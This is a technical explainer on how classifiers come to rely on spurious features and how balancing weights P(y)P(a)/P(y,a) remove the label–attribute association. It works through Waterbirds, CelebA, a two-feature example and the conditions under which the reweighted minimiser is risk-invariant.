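# Reweighting training data to remove a spurious association between a label and a non-causal feature

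## How a model comes to rely on a spurious feature

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between the label a model should predict and an irrelevant feature of its inputs. It is present in the training data but may weaken or reverse where people use the model. Reweighting, one of the simpler remedies, counts some training examples more heavily than others so that the feature is no longer associated with the label in the weighted data. Whether that is enough depends on the data and the model, for reasons that are easier to follow once it is clear why ordinary training picks up the feature.

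The standard example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training images stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The classifier minimises its training error by using the landscape to tell the animals apart, so it fails on cows photographed on a beach.

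### Terms

A classifier takes an input x, here a photograph, and predicts its label y. The spurious attribute a is a recorded property of the example, such as the type of background, that correlates with the label in the training data but has no causal link to it. The model receives the pixels of the photograph, not the recorded attribute. The pixels that reflect the label (the shape of the animal) are the core feature, and those that reflect the attribute (the grass) are the spurious feature.

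Training also needs a loss ℓ, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Each example contributes one term to the training loss, so a kind of example that makes up 1% of the data contributes 1% of the terms. A model can do badly on those examples and raise its loss only a little.

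To measure how much relying on a spurious attribute hurts accuracy, researchers split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, which gives four groups if both are binary. The majority groups are those in which the attribute agrees with the label in the usual way, and the rest are minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a reason to prefer it to average accuracy. If the groups may appear in any proportions when the model is in use, the worst expected loss over all those mixtures is the loss in the worst single group.

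### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets recur throughout this literature. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by using hand-made outlines to cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background. The same researchers also adapted CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, using blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists the training counts for both datasets.

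| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 72.9% | majority |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | minority |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | minority |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | majority |
| CelebA | Not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | minority |
| CelebA | Not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | majority |
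| CelebA | Blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | majority |
| CelebA | Blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | minority |

Non-blond women are the largest group in CelebA, but *Just Train Twice* (2021) classes them, along with blond men, as a minority group. "Minority" here means that a group goes against the correlation, whatever its size. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men, so being female raises the odds of blond hair roughly fifteenfold, and non-blond women go against that trend. In Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images, whereas in CelebA, a classifier that used only gender could do no better than to answer "not blond" every time. Gender causes errors in CelebA by swaying the classifier's answer when it is otherwise unsure.

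Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard pretrained image network, on both datasets with ERM. On Waterbirds it reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The failure barely affects the average, because getting half of a group wrong lowers the average by only about half a percentage point if the group has about 1% of the examples. For Waterbirds, they weighted the average by the training proportions because they had deliberately balanced the backgrounds in the test set. The worst-group figure for CelebA is a little rough, with a standard error of nearly four points, because *SAGE* (2026) counts only 180 blond men in the test set.

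The problem persists across model sizes. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used ERM to train models of many sizes, including some large enough to fit every training example. Larger models had lower average error, but worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every size.

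### An example with two features

A case small enough to solve by hand shows why a model comes to rely on a spurious feature. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature c and the spurious feature s take the same two values; c agrees with y 80% of the time, and s agrees with y 90% of the time. The features are independent given y, so s disagrees with y 10% of the time whether or not c does. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that s measures the attribute a without error.

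Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label once both features are known. It is easiest to work in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1. The balanced labels contribute ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and because the features are independent given the label, their contributions simply add:

log-odds of y = +1 given c and s = c · ln(0.8/0.2) + s · ln(0.9/0.1) = c · ln 4 + s · ln 9 ≈ 1.39c + 2.20s

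The best prediction is the sign of this sum. Since 2.20 is larger than 1.39, the sign is always the sign of s. Per 1,000 training examples, this happens:

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Examples | Log-odds for the true label | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 720 | +3.58 | right |
| wrong | right | 180 | +0.81 | right |
| right | wrong | 80 | −0.81 | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 20 | −3.58 | wrong |

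The predictor is right 90% of the time. It scores 100% on the majority groups (the first two rows) and 0% on the minority groups (the last two). The core feature affects the predictor's confidence but never changes its answer. The predictor is 97% confident when the core feature agrees with s and 69% confident when it disagrees.

No predictor is more accurate on the training distribution than one that follows the spurious feature, s. The two features conflict in 260 cases per 1,000, and s is right in 180 of them. A predictor that followed the core feature, c, would get those 180 wrong and the other 80 right, so overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%, although it would be 80% in every group. Using s also lowers log loss, the usual loss for classifiers. The best predictor that uses both features has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.50 for the best one that uses only c. More data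 from the same source would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data. A more flexible model would not help either, because ERM has already found the predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same structure with slightly different numbers, as an abstraction of Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with their label. The core bit matches the label 75% of the time, and the spurious bit matches it 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other. The ERM solution's binary prediction is again the sign of the spurious bit.

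### When the core feature is the better one

Unlike in this example, the designers of Waterbirds derived the label from the species, so a model that identified every bird correctly would gain nothing from the background. Many standard benchmarks share this property. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats tasks as canonical when the core feature is perfectly informative but harder to learn, while the spurious feature is imperfect but easy to learn.

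The reliance must then arise during training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns the spurious feature faster early in training whenever that feature is stronger than the core feature, even after its strength is discounted for how often it fails to match the label. The Waterbirds results of 2019 fit this. After one pass through the training data, the ERM model had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% accuracy in the worst group, close to the 95% and 0% that a classifier using only backgrounds would have.

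The two-feature example applies indirectly to Waterbirds. The bird determines the label, but a network can misidentify the bird from pixels. As long as the network identifies the bird less reliably than the background, its prediction follows the background when the two conflict. It is less clear how far this applies to a network that has trained for a long time, because such a network can also memorise the exceptions.

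### After a correlation shift

This reliance does harm only when the model is used on data unlike its training data. The harm comes from a correlation shift, a change in how often each attribute value occurs with each label while everything else stays fixed. In the example, only q changes, the probability that s agrees with y, which was 0.9 in training. The ERM predictor follows s, so its accuracy is q, while a predictor that follows c has accuracy 0.8 for any q.

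The two predictors perform equally well at q = 0.8, so the ERM predictor is still ahead after a mild shift. At q = 0.5, where the attribute is unrelated to the label, it does no better than chance. At q = 0.1 it is confidently wrong nine times in ten, and its log loss rises to 1.51, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that always assigns each label a probability of 0.5. Kamath and colleagues find the same pattern under squared loss when they flip their spurious bit (0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero). Accuracy within each group is still 100% or 0%, and overall performance changes only because the mix of groups does.

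Such shifts can arise naturally. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that searches clinical notes from two hospitals for mentions of substance abuse. One hospital first supplies notes selected because they are likely to contain such mentions, then later supplies notes from its ordinary flow of patients. A model that has learned to treat that hospital's phrasing as a sign of substance abuse will then overestimate how often it occurs. In experiments on three text datasets with mixed sources, the researchers trained models on one correlation between source and label and tested them on a range of others, holding the overall frequency of each source and each label constant. ERM's performance fell almost linearly as the test correlation moved towards the reverse of the training one, much as the accuracy q does here. Choosing the best point to stop training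 did not prevent this decline, even with access to the shifted test data.

### What "non-causal" means, and why the data cannot show it

A mallard cut from a photo of a pond and pasted into one of a bamboo forest is still a waterbird. The background is non-causal because changing it does not change the label. The association between the two comes from how someone assembled the dataset. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models it as biased sampling from a population in which attribute and label are unrelated. The distinction is less clear in CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender. If women dye their hair blond more often than men do, gender has some causal effect on the label, and calling it spurious depends on a judgement that a hair-colour classifier should rely on hair.

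Accounts also differ on the causal relationships. In some models the label produces the spurious feature, and in others a third factor influences both. Their shared view is closer to the working definition from Arjovsky and colleagues, which calls a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Because this definition concerns data that nobody has collected yet, no statistic of the training sample can establish that a correlation is spurious.

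*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this, starting from an example much like the one above. Two binary features agree with the label 75% and 85% of the time. In one account of where the data came from, the 75% feature is the core one and the 85% feature is spurious, agreeing with the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In a rival account, the 85% feature is the core one and the 75% feature is spurious, agreeing 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. When the halves are pooled, both accounts give every combination of features and label the same probability. No algorithm that sees only the pooled examples can tell the accounts apart, and whatever it learns will fail under one of them. The paper's general theorem extends this to essentially any distribution that contains a spurious feature. This includes the 80/90 example, where swapping the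 names of the two features makes the ERM predictor that seemed wrong the right one.

Colored MNIST fits the first account, with digit shape as the core feature and colour as the spurious one. MCOLOR was built as its counterpart, with colour as core and shape as spurious. ERM reached 86.4% training accuracy on one and 86.3% on the other. After the spurious correlation was reversed, it scored 14.5% on Colored MNIST and 80.1% on MCOLOR. A method designed to discover the spurious feature unaided scored 67.2% on Colored MNIST and 17.8% on MCOLOR, because its built-in preference happens to suit Colored MNIST.

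Other rules of thumb have the same weakness. Treating the simpler feature as the spurious one works on Colored MNIST when the task is to name digits, but Li and colleagues point out that it fails when the task is to name colours. Predictive strength doesn't reliably identify the spurious feature either. In the comparisons reported in *FiLoRA* (2026), spurious features alone separated the labels about as well as core features alone, and sometimes better.

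The pooled sample alone does not show which feature is spurious, so that information has to come from outside it. One source is a division of the data into environments, such as hospitals or years, across which the spurious correlation varies. Given such a division, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 66.4% and 84.7% on Lin's two datasets. But *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the spurious relation is the same in every environment, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable. Alternatively, a person can decide that the background is irrelevant and record the background of each training image, which is the information needed to compute the weights.

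## The weights that make label and feature independent

Once someone has recorded the background of every training image, the weights follow from a choice about which distribution the weighted data should represent. In the training distribution P, the label y and the attribute a go together. The aim is a balanced distribution Q in which they are independent and nothing else changes: each label and each attribute value is as frequent as before, and the images within any one group look as they did. These requirements leave only one candidate:

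Q(x, y, a) = P(y) · P(a) · P(x | y, a)

The training distribution factorises in a similar way, as P(x, y, a) = P(y, a) · P(x | y, a). Dividing Q by P gives the number of times each example should count:

w(y, a) = P(y) · P(a) / P(y, a)

Each group's weight is the share of the data it would have if label and attribute were independent, divided by the share it actually has. The factor P(x | y, a) cancels, so the weight depends only on the group, and computing it takes four counts and no model of the images. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) calls Q the jointly balanced distribution and defines it by the same ratio.

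If the training set has no examples of a group, such as waterbirds on land, the formula's denominator for that group is zero, and no weight can make up for the missing examples. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, therefore assume overlap, meaning that every combination of label and attribute that could occur under Q also occurs under P.

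### Why the weighted loss estimates the loss under Q

Fix a model θ and write R(y, a) for its expected loss within one group. The expected weighted loss on the training distribution is a sum over groups, and the denominator of the weight cancels the group's frequency:

E_P[w(y, a) · ℓ(θ; x, y)]
= Σ P(y, a) · w(y, a) · R(y, a)
= Σ P(y) · P(a) · R(y, a)
= E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

The last step holds because R(y, a) is the same under P and Q, which differ only in how common the groups are. Averaging over n training examples does not change the expectation, so (1/n) Σᵢ w(yᵢ, aᵢ) · ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) is an unbiased estimate of the loss under Q, even though the examples are drawn from P.

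The proof assumes that the model was chosen without using the data. If a model is fitted to the sample, its weighted loss on that sample will usually be lower than its loss under Q, just as a model trained without weights does better on its training set than on new data.

The proof also assumes that the true probabilities are known. In practice, people estimate them from the training counts, which gives w = n_y · n_a / (n · n_ya), where n_y, n_a and n_ya count the examples with that label, that attribute value and both. This biases a group's expected share of the total weight by (P(y, a) − P(y)P(a))/n, which is about 0.003 percentage points for a dataset with the size and proportions of Waterbirds.

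Makar and colleagues state their result for weights divided by their sum but prove it for undivided weights. In general, dividing by a random sum causes a small bias. The two versions are equivalent when the weights are computed from the training counts, because those weights always add up to n if no group is empty.

### The two-feature example, reweighted

In the example from the previous section, the spurious feature s agrees with the label 90% of the time. Both labels and both values of s have probability 0.5, so each of the four groups would have 25% of the data if s and the label were independent. Instead, each majority group, where s agrees with the label, has 45%, and each minority group has 5%. The weights are therefore 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.556 for majority examples and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for minority examples.

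| Core feature | Spurious feature | Examples | Weight | Weighted count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | 720 | 0.556 | 400 |
| wrong | right | 180 | 0.556 | 100 |
| right | wrong | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| wrong | wrong | 20 | 5 | 100 |

In the weighted data s is right 500 times in 1,000, no better than a coin flip. The core feature is still right 800 times in 1,000, because every example in a group has the same weight and the weights therefore cannot change how reliable c is within it. The best prediction becomes:

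log-odds of y = +1 given c and s = c · ln(0.8/0.2) + s · ln(0.5/0.5) ≈ 1.39c + 0

When s = +1, an example with label +1 has weight 0.556 and one with label −1 has weight 5, a ratio of one to nine. Weighting therefore subtracts ln 9 from the log-odds of label +1, which exactly cancels the contribution of s. When s = −1, the ratio is reversed, so weighting adds ln 9 instead.

The reweighted minimiser therefore follows c and is right 80% of the time in every group. Under Q its log loss is 0.50, compared with 0.88 for the ERM predictor. On the original distribution, however, its accuracy is 80% rather than 90%. The lost 10 percentage points came from a correlation that held in the training data, and someone who expects it to keep holding has no reason to give them up.

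On real data, weighting does not always reduce performance on the original distribution. Makar and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using data sampled so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. They scored the networks by the probability of ranking a random patient with pneumonia above a random one without it. Weighting raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 on test data with the same correlation, and from 0.62 to 0.69 on test data without it. The second difference is about the size of the unweighted network's standard error over five runs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, weighting could not have improved the score on the original distribution, so that gain must come from the limited sample or from the way the networks trained.

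The cancellation relies on c and s being independent given the label. The next section gives the general conditions the data must meet for the reweighted minimiser to ignore the spurious feature.

### The weights for Waterbirds and CelebA

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by P(y) gives w = P(a)/P(a | y), so a group's weight is above one if its attribute value is rarer among examples with its label than in the whole dataset.

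| Dataset | Group | P(a) | P(a given y) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 74.1% | 95.0% | 0.780 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 25.9% | 5.0% | 5.18 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 74.1% | 5.0% | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 25.9% | 95.0% | 0.273 |
| CelebA | Not blond, female | 58.1% | 51.7% | 1.12 |
| CelebA | Not blond, male | 41.9% | 48.3% | 0.869 |
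| CelebA | Blond, female | 58.1% | 94.3% | 0.616 |
| CelebA | Blond, male | 41.9% | 5.7% | 7.34 |

In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water each make up 5% of their class, but a waterbird on land has nearly three times the weight of a landbird on water. This is because land backgrounds are nearly three times as common as water backgrounds, so if label and background were independent, 74.1% of waterbirds would be on land but only 25.9% of landbirds would be on water. A waterbird on land has 54 times the weight of a waterbird on water.

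In CelebA, non-blond women have a weight of 1.12 even though they are the largest group. Weights based on group size alone would have been below 1 for these women. The groups with weights above 1 are thus the same minority groups as those defined by the direction of the correlation.

Weights that make the label and background independent remove the information that the background gives about the label, but they don't make the groups equal in size. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that in the Waterbirds training set, landbirds are 98.4% of the birds on land backgrounds and 14.8% of those on water. After weighting, they are 76.8% on both, which is their share of the whole dataset. Landbirds on land still make up 57% of the weighted data, because landbirds and land backgrounds are both common.

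### Other schemes with similar names

Several other weighting schemes are also called balancing, but some leave the correlation in place. The next table shows six schemes applied to the Waterbirds training set, with the weights in each scaled to sum to 4,795. The last column gives the percentage of waterbirds among images with each type of background. The two percentages match only if label and attribute are independent.

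| Weight proportional to | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Waterbirds on land / on water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no weighting) | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 1.6% / 85.2% |
| 1/P(y) (class balancing) | 2,278 | 120 | 121 | 2,277 | 5.0% / 95.0% |
| 1/P(a) (attribute balancing) | 2,360 | 355 | 38 | 2,042 | 1.6% / 85.2% |
| P(y)P(a)/P(y,a) (balancing weights) | 2,729 | 953 | 825 | 288 | 23.2% / 23.2% |
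| 1/P(a given y) | 1,841 | 1,841 | 557 | 557 | 23.2% / 23.2% |
| 1/P(y,a) (uniform groups) | 1,199 | 1,199 | 1,199 | 1,199 | 50% / 50% |

Class balancing makes the two labels equally common, and attribute balancing does the same for the backgrounds. Schrouff and colleagues point out that neither makes label and attribute independent. Under independence the odds ratio would be 1, but in the raw counts it is (3,498 × 1,057)/(184 × 56) ≈ 359, and neither method changes it. Class balancing multiplies both landbird counts by one number and both waterbird counts by another, and each number cancels because it appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The multipliers in attribute balancing cancel in the same way, so applying one method after the other also leaves the odds ratio unchanged.

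To remove the association, a scheme has to divide by the joint frequency P(y, a). Any weight of the form f(y) · g(a)/P(y, a) works, because each group's weighted frequency is then f(y) · g(a), the product of a label term and an attribute term. The last three schemes in the table have this form. Only the balancing weights keep both the label and attribute frequencies unchanged.

Uniform group weights are common in practice. Sagawa and colleagues used them as the baseline for their method, which directly minimises the loss of the worst group. If both variables are split evenly, as in the two-feature example, uniform weights and balancing weights are the same up to a constant factor. In Waterbirds they differ, because uniform weights raise the share of waterbirds from 23.2% to 50%. For a model that ignores the background, this adds ln(3,682/1,113) ≈ 1.20 to the log-odds of "waterbird" for every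 image. The model then predicts "waterbird" whenever a model trained with balancing weights would give that label a probability above 23.2%, rather than 50%.

That shift is useful when every group matters equally, because it stops doubtful cases from defaulting to the common class. It is a drawback when the predicted probabilities have to match the real frequency of waterbirds. Comparing two published reweighting results requires knowing which weights each used, since part of a gain in worst-group accuracy can come from the moved threshold rather than from the model relying less on the background.

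The Waterbirds test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024), so the backgrounds are balanced but only 22% of the birds are waterbirds. This matches neither of these two schemes. The closest match in the table is 1/P(a given y), which balances the backgrounds without changing the label proportions.

### Weighting, sampling and discarding

There are three common ways to apply a target distribution. The first and most direct is to multiply each example's loss by its weight. The second, weighted sampling, leaves the losses unweighted and draws examples with probability proportional to their weight. If the weights of the n examples average one, each draw selects example i with probability wᵢ/n, so the expected loss of a draw is Σᵢ (wᵢ/n) · ℓᵢ, the same as the average weighted loss in the first method.

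Weighting the loss and weighted sampling differ in what the network receives at each training step. Networks usually train on small random batches. An unweighted batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and more than a fifth of such batches contain none. When one does appear, its loss is multiplied by 14.7. With weighted sampling, an average batch contains about 22 waterbirds on land and their losses need no multiplier, but they are repeats of the same 56 photographs. Sagawa and colleagues sampled each group with equal probability. They chose sampling because an earlier study had found it more effective than similar methods.

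Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all are the same size. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Since the groups end up equal, it targets the same distribution as uniform weights. Schrouff and colleagues treat it as another way to reach Q, which is strictly true only if both variables were evenly split to begin with. To reach Q by discarding examples, one would keep each with probability proportional to its balancing weight. In Waterbirds that would leave about 326 images, including all 56 waterbirds on land but only about 20 of the waterbirds on water.

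With unlimited data, these methods lead to the same model whenever they target the same distribution, because each minimises the same expected loss. With finite data, their results differ because large weights make the estimated loss noisier, discarding examples loses information about the common groups, and a network that can fit every training example responds quite differently to discarding than to weighting.

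Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe two ways to resample a dataset to the group sizes that independence would give. One duplicates or drops members of a group at random. The other ranks examples by their predicted probability of a positive label and duplicates or drops those closest to the decision boundary. Both give the right group sizes, but the boundary-based method also changes the distribution of examples within each group, P(x | y, a). The proof above assumes this distribution stays fixed, so it does not apply to that method.

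### Where the weights come from

The idea comes from survey sampling. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) deals with samples in which some members of a population are more likely to be picked than others. Its estimator of a population total, which *Unequal probability sampling* describes, divides each sampled value by that member's probability of selection, so someone with a one in ten chance of selection represents ten people. A training set with too few waterbirds on land is a similar kind of sample, with the balanced distribution as the population.

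Shimodaira (2000) applied such weights to prediction in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, but the probability of each label given the input does not. Weighting each training example's loss by p_test(x)/p_train(x) then gives the expected loss on the test distribution. Kimura and Hino (2024) derive this with the same cancellation as above in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, and note that the estimator is unbiased but unstable in small samples.

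Under covariate shift, the problem Shimodaira studied, the true relationship between input and label stays the same, so weights matter in the long run only if the model is too simple to express it. The relationship does change in the spurious-feature problem. In the two-feature example, an input with c = −1 and s = +1 has label +1 with probability 0.69 under P and 0.2 under Q. Without weights, even a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would learn 0.69 instead of 0.2.

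The closest match to the formula is in causal inference, where researchers estimate a treatment's effect from records of patients who were not assigned to it at random. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) presented estimators that weight patients by the inverse probability of the treatment they received. The plain weight is 1/P(A | L), where A is the treatment and L is the patient's characteristics. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* also gives a "stabilized" weight, P(A)/P(A | L), which usually has less extreme values. Replacing the treatment with the attribute and the characteristics with the label turns the stabilized weight into P(a)/P(a | y), the balancing weight, and the plain weight into 1/P(a | y), the fifth row of the table of schemes. Epidemiologists call the weighted patients a pseudo-population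 in which treatment and characteristics are independent, and Q is a pseudo-population in the same sense.

In *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the causal interpretation explicit. They resample training data to imitate the inputs that would result if someone set the label by intervention, cutting its link to a confounder, a variable that influences both label and input. For a recorded confounder u, the distribution of inputs after setting the label to y is Σ P(x | y, u) · P(u), summed over the values of u. When u is the attribute, this equals the distribution of images given the label under Q.

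Fairness researchers call the same formula "reweighing". Kamiran and Calders credit it to one of the earlier papers their article extends, and illustrate it with a dataset of ten job applicants. Four of the five men got the job, as did two of the five women. Each successful woman gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.5, each unsuccessful woman 0.67, each successful man 0.75 and the one unsuccessful man 2. In the weighted data, the success rate is 60% for both men and women. The fairness toolkit AIF360 includes the method.

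The same arithmetic can be used for different reasons. In one of Kamiran and Calders's scenarios, an employment bureau's records reflect years of favouritism towards white men, so the recorded outcomes are suspect. In Waterbirds, nobody doubts the bird labels, and the only problem is how often each type of bird appears against each background.

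## When the reweighted minimiser ignores the spurious feature

In the two-feature example, weighting cancelled the contribution of the spurious feature exactly. It did so because the core feature depended only on the label and the spurious feature only on the attribute. The same structure is enough for features of any kind. Suppose the input x consists of a core part c and a spurious part s, and that within each group

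P(c, s | y, a) = P(c | y) · P(s | a)

In the Waterbirds dataset, this would mean that waterbirds vary in the same way on land as on water, and water scenes vary in the same way behind either kind of bird.

To predict the label under the balanced distribution Q, apply Bayes' rule and sum over the attribute, since the model does not receive it:

Q(y | c, s) ∝ Σₐ P(y) · P(a) · P(c | y) · P(s | a)
= P(y) · P(c | y) · [Σₐ P(a) · P(s | a)]

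The bracket has the same value for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Q(y | c, s) is therefore proportional to P(y) · P(c | y), so it equals P(y | c). On the training distribution, P(a | y) would replace P(a), and the bracket would become P(s | y). That factor differs between labels, so ERM gains from using the spurious part.

Expected log loss and squared loss are lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. A model that can output any function of x therefore minimises its loss under Q by predicting Q(y | x). The expected weighted loss equals the loss under Q, so the reweighted minimiser is also Q(y | x), which equals P(y | c), the best prediction from the core part alone. With other losses, the best output for an input still depends only on Q(y | x), so the minimiser still ignores the spurious feature except where two outputs tie.

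The attribute frequencies P(a) appear only in the bracket that cancels, so they do not affect the result. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove a more general version of this in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. Balancing weights and the 1/P(a | y) weights therefore have the same minimiser in the long run, although they give the backgrounds different frequencies. The label frequencies P(y) do not cancel, so uniform group weights move the threshold.

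### More general conditions

The structure above is slightly too strict for Waterbirds. The pasted bird hides part of the scene, so which background pixels are visible depends on the bird's outline. Makar and colleagues allow for this by letting the rest of the image depend on both the attribute and the core part. They assume that the label and the attribute are correlated without either causing the other, that the label affects the image only through the core part, and that the core part can be recovered exactly from the image. The bracket in the proof then becomes Σₐ P(a) · P(x | c, a), which still does not involve the label.

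The best predictor under Q uses only the core part and is an optimal risk-invariant predictor (their Proposition 1). A predictor is risk-invariant if its expected loss is the same under every correlation shift, and optimal if no other risk-invariant predictor has a lower loss.

The second part takes two steps. First, a correlation shift changes P(a | y) but not P(y) or P(c | y). The loss of a predictor that uses only c depends only on P(y) and P(c | y), so the shift cannot change it. Second, Q is one of the distributions that a correlation shift can produce. If another risk-invariant predictor had a lower loss, it would also have a lower loss under Q, which is impossible because the reweighted minimiser has the lowest loss under Q.

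Schrouff and colleagues replace the causal assumptions with statements about independence. Their Proposition 4.2 gives two conditions on the balanced data that together make the minimiser risk-invariant. Corollary 4.3 gives two conditions on the original training data, which are easier to check when the parts of the input are separate columns in a table. In the table below, r is all of the input except the core part.

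| Result | Condition | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposition 4.2 | Under Q, the expected label given x equals the expected label given c | In the balanced data, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once the core part is known |
| Proposition 4.2 | Under Q, c is independent of a given y | In the balanced data, examples with the same label have the same mix of core parts whatever their attribute |
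| Corollary 4.3 | Under P, r is independent of y and c jointly, given a | Among training examples with the same attribute, the rest of the input is unrelated to the label and the core part |
| Corollary 4.3 | Under P, c is independent of a given y | In the training data, examples with the same label have the same mix of core parts whatever their attribute |

The first condition of Proposition 4.2 makes the core part a sufficient statistic for the label, but it does not by itself make the loss invariant. Suppose the attribute is fog and the core part is the visible image of the bird, including any blur. Nothing else in the photograph helps to identify the bird, so the core part is sufficient. But if the best possible classifier is right 90% of the time in clear air and 60% in fog, the loss rises whenever fog becomes more common. This case violates the second condition because the distribution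 of core parts differs between foggy and clear photographs of the same species.

The conditions in Corollary 4.3 are sufficient but not necessary. They amount to the factorisation at the start of this section, so they are stricter than those of Makar and colleagues. Schrouff and colleagues also describe the minimiser as optimal for every correlation shift, but this is true only among risk-invariant predictors. In the two-feature example, the ERM predictor outperforms the reweighted minimiser on the training distribution.

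### A test on data that meet the conditions

Schrouff and colleagues built a dataset with this structure from MNIST's handwritten digits. The label recorded whether the digit was below five, with 2% of labels wrong, and the attribute set the colour of a patch of noise at the top of the image. In the original version, 95% of the images with one label had red noise and 90% of those with the other had blue. They trained some convolutional networks on 30,000 images from this version and others on 30,000 from a balanced version, and tested both groups on images whose noise colour was unrelated to the label.

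| Training data | Accuracy on own distribution | Accuracy when colour is unrelated to label | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy of recovering colour from the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 99.6% |
| Balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 48.6% |

The last column shows how well a second classifier could recover the noise colour from the network's internal representation just before the output. For networks trained on balanced data, it did no better than chance, so they had apparently not learned the colour. This goes beyond the guarantee, which concerns only a model's output. The researchers drew a balanced sample instead of weighting the original one, so the experiment does not test weighting itself.

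### Every group must be non-empty

Overlap requires that no group be empty, and weighting can do less to fix a violation of this premise than of any other. Suppose that s and a always agree with the label in the two-feature example. The two majority groups each have 50% of the data, but would have 25% under independence, so every example has weight 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Halving every term of the loss does not move its minimum, so the reweighted minimiser is the ERM predictor.

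With unlimited data, the reweighted minimiser ignores s completely at any agreement below 100%. The minority weight is 50 at 99% agreement and 500 at 99.9%. In practice, a sample of 1,000 examples at 99.9% agreement contains about one minority example, and that example would account for nearly half of the weighted loss.

A single empty group is also a problem. If Waterbirds had no waterbirds on land, reweighting could make label and background independent only by removing all the waterbirds or all the land images. Removing the waterbirds would leave only one class. A model could still be trained without the land images, but the remaining data would not determine its predictions on land.

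### The core part must be sufficient

The weights make the label and the attribute independent, but the guarantee also requires them to be independent given the image. Puli and colleagues make this condition explicit, and it can fail even in perfectly balanced data. If a pixel's brightness is the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background, knowing the background helps to work out the bird's contribution. The best predictor under Q then uses the background this way, even though the background alone does not predict the label.

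Whether a core part can be separated in this way depends on the subject matter. In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) consider the separation plausible for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays when the attribute is the patient's sex, because sex has little effect on how pneumonia looks in the image. They consider it implausible for detecting heart conditions in electrocardiograms when the attribute is age, because the same condition looks very different in a child and an adult.

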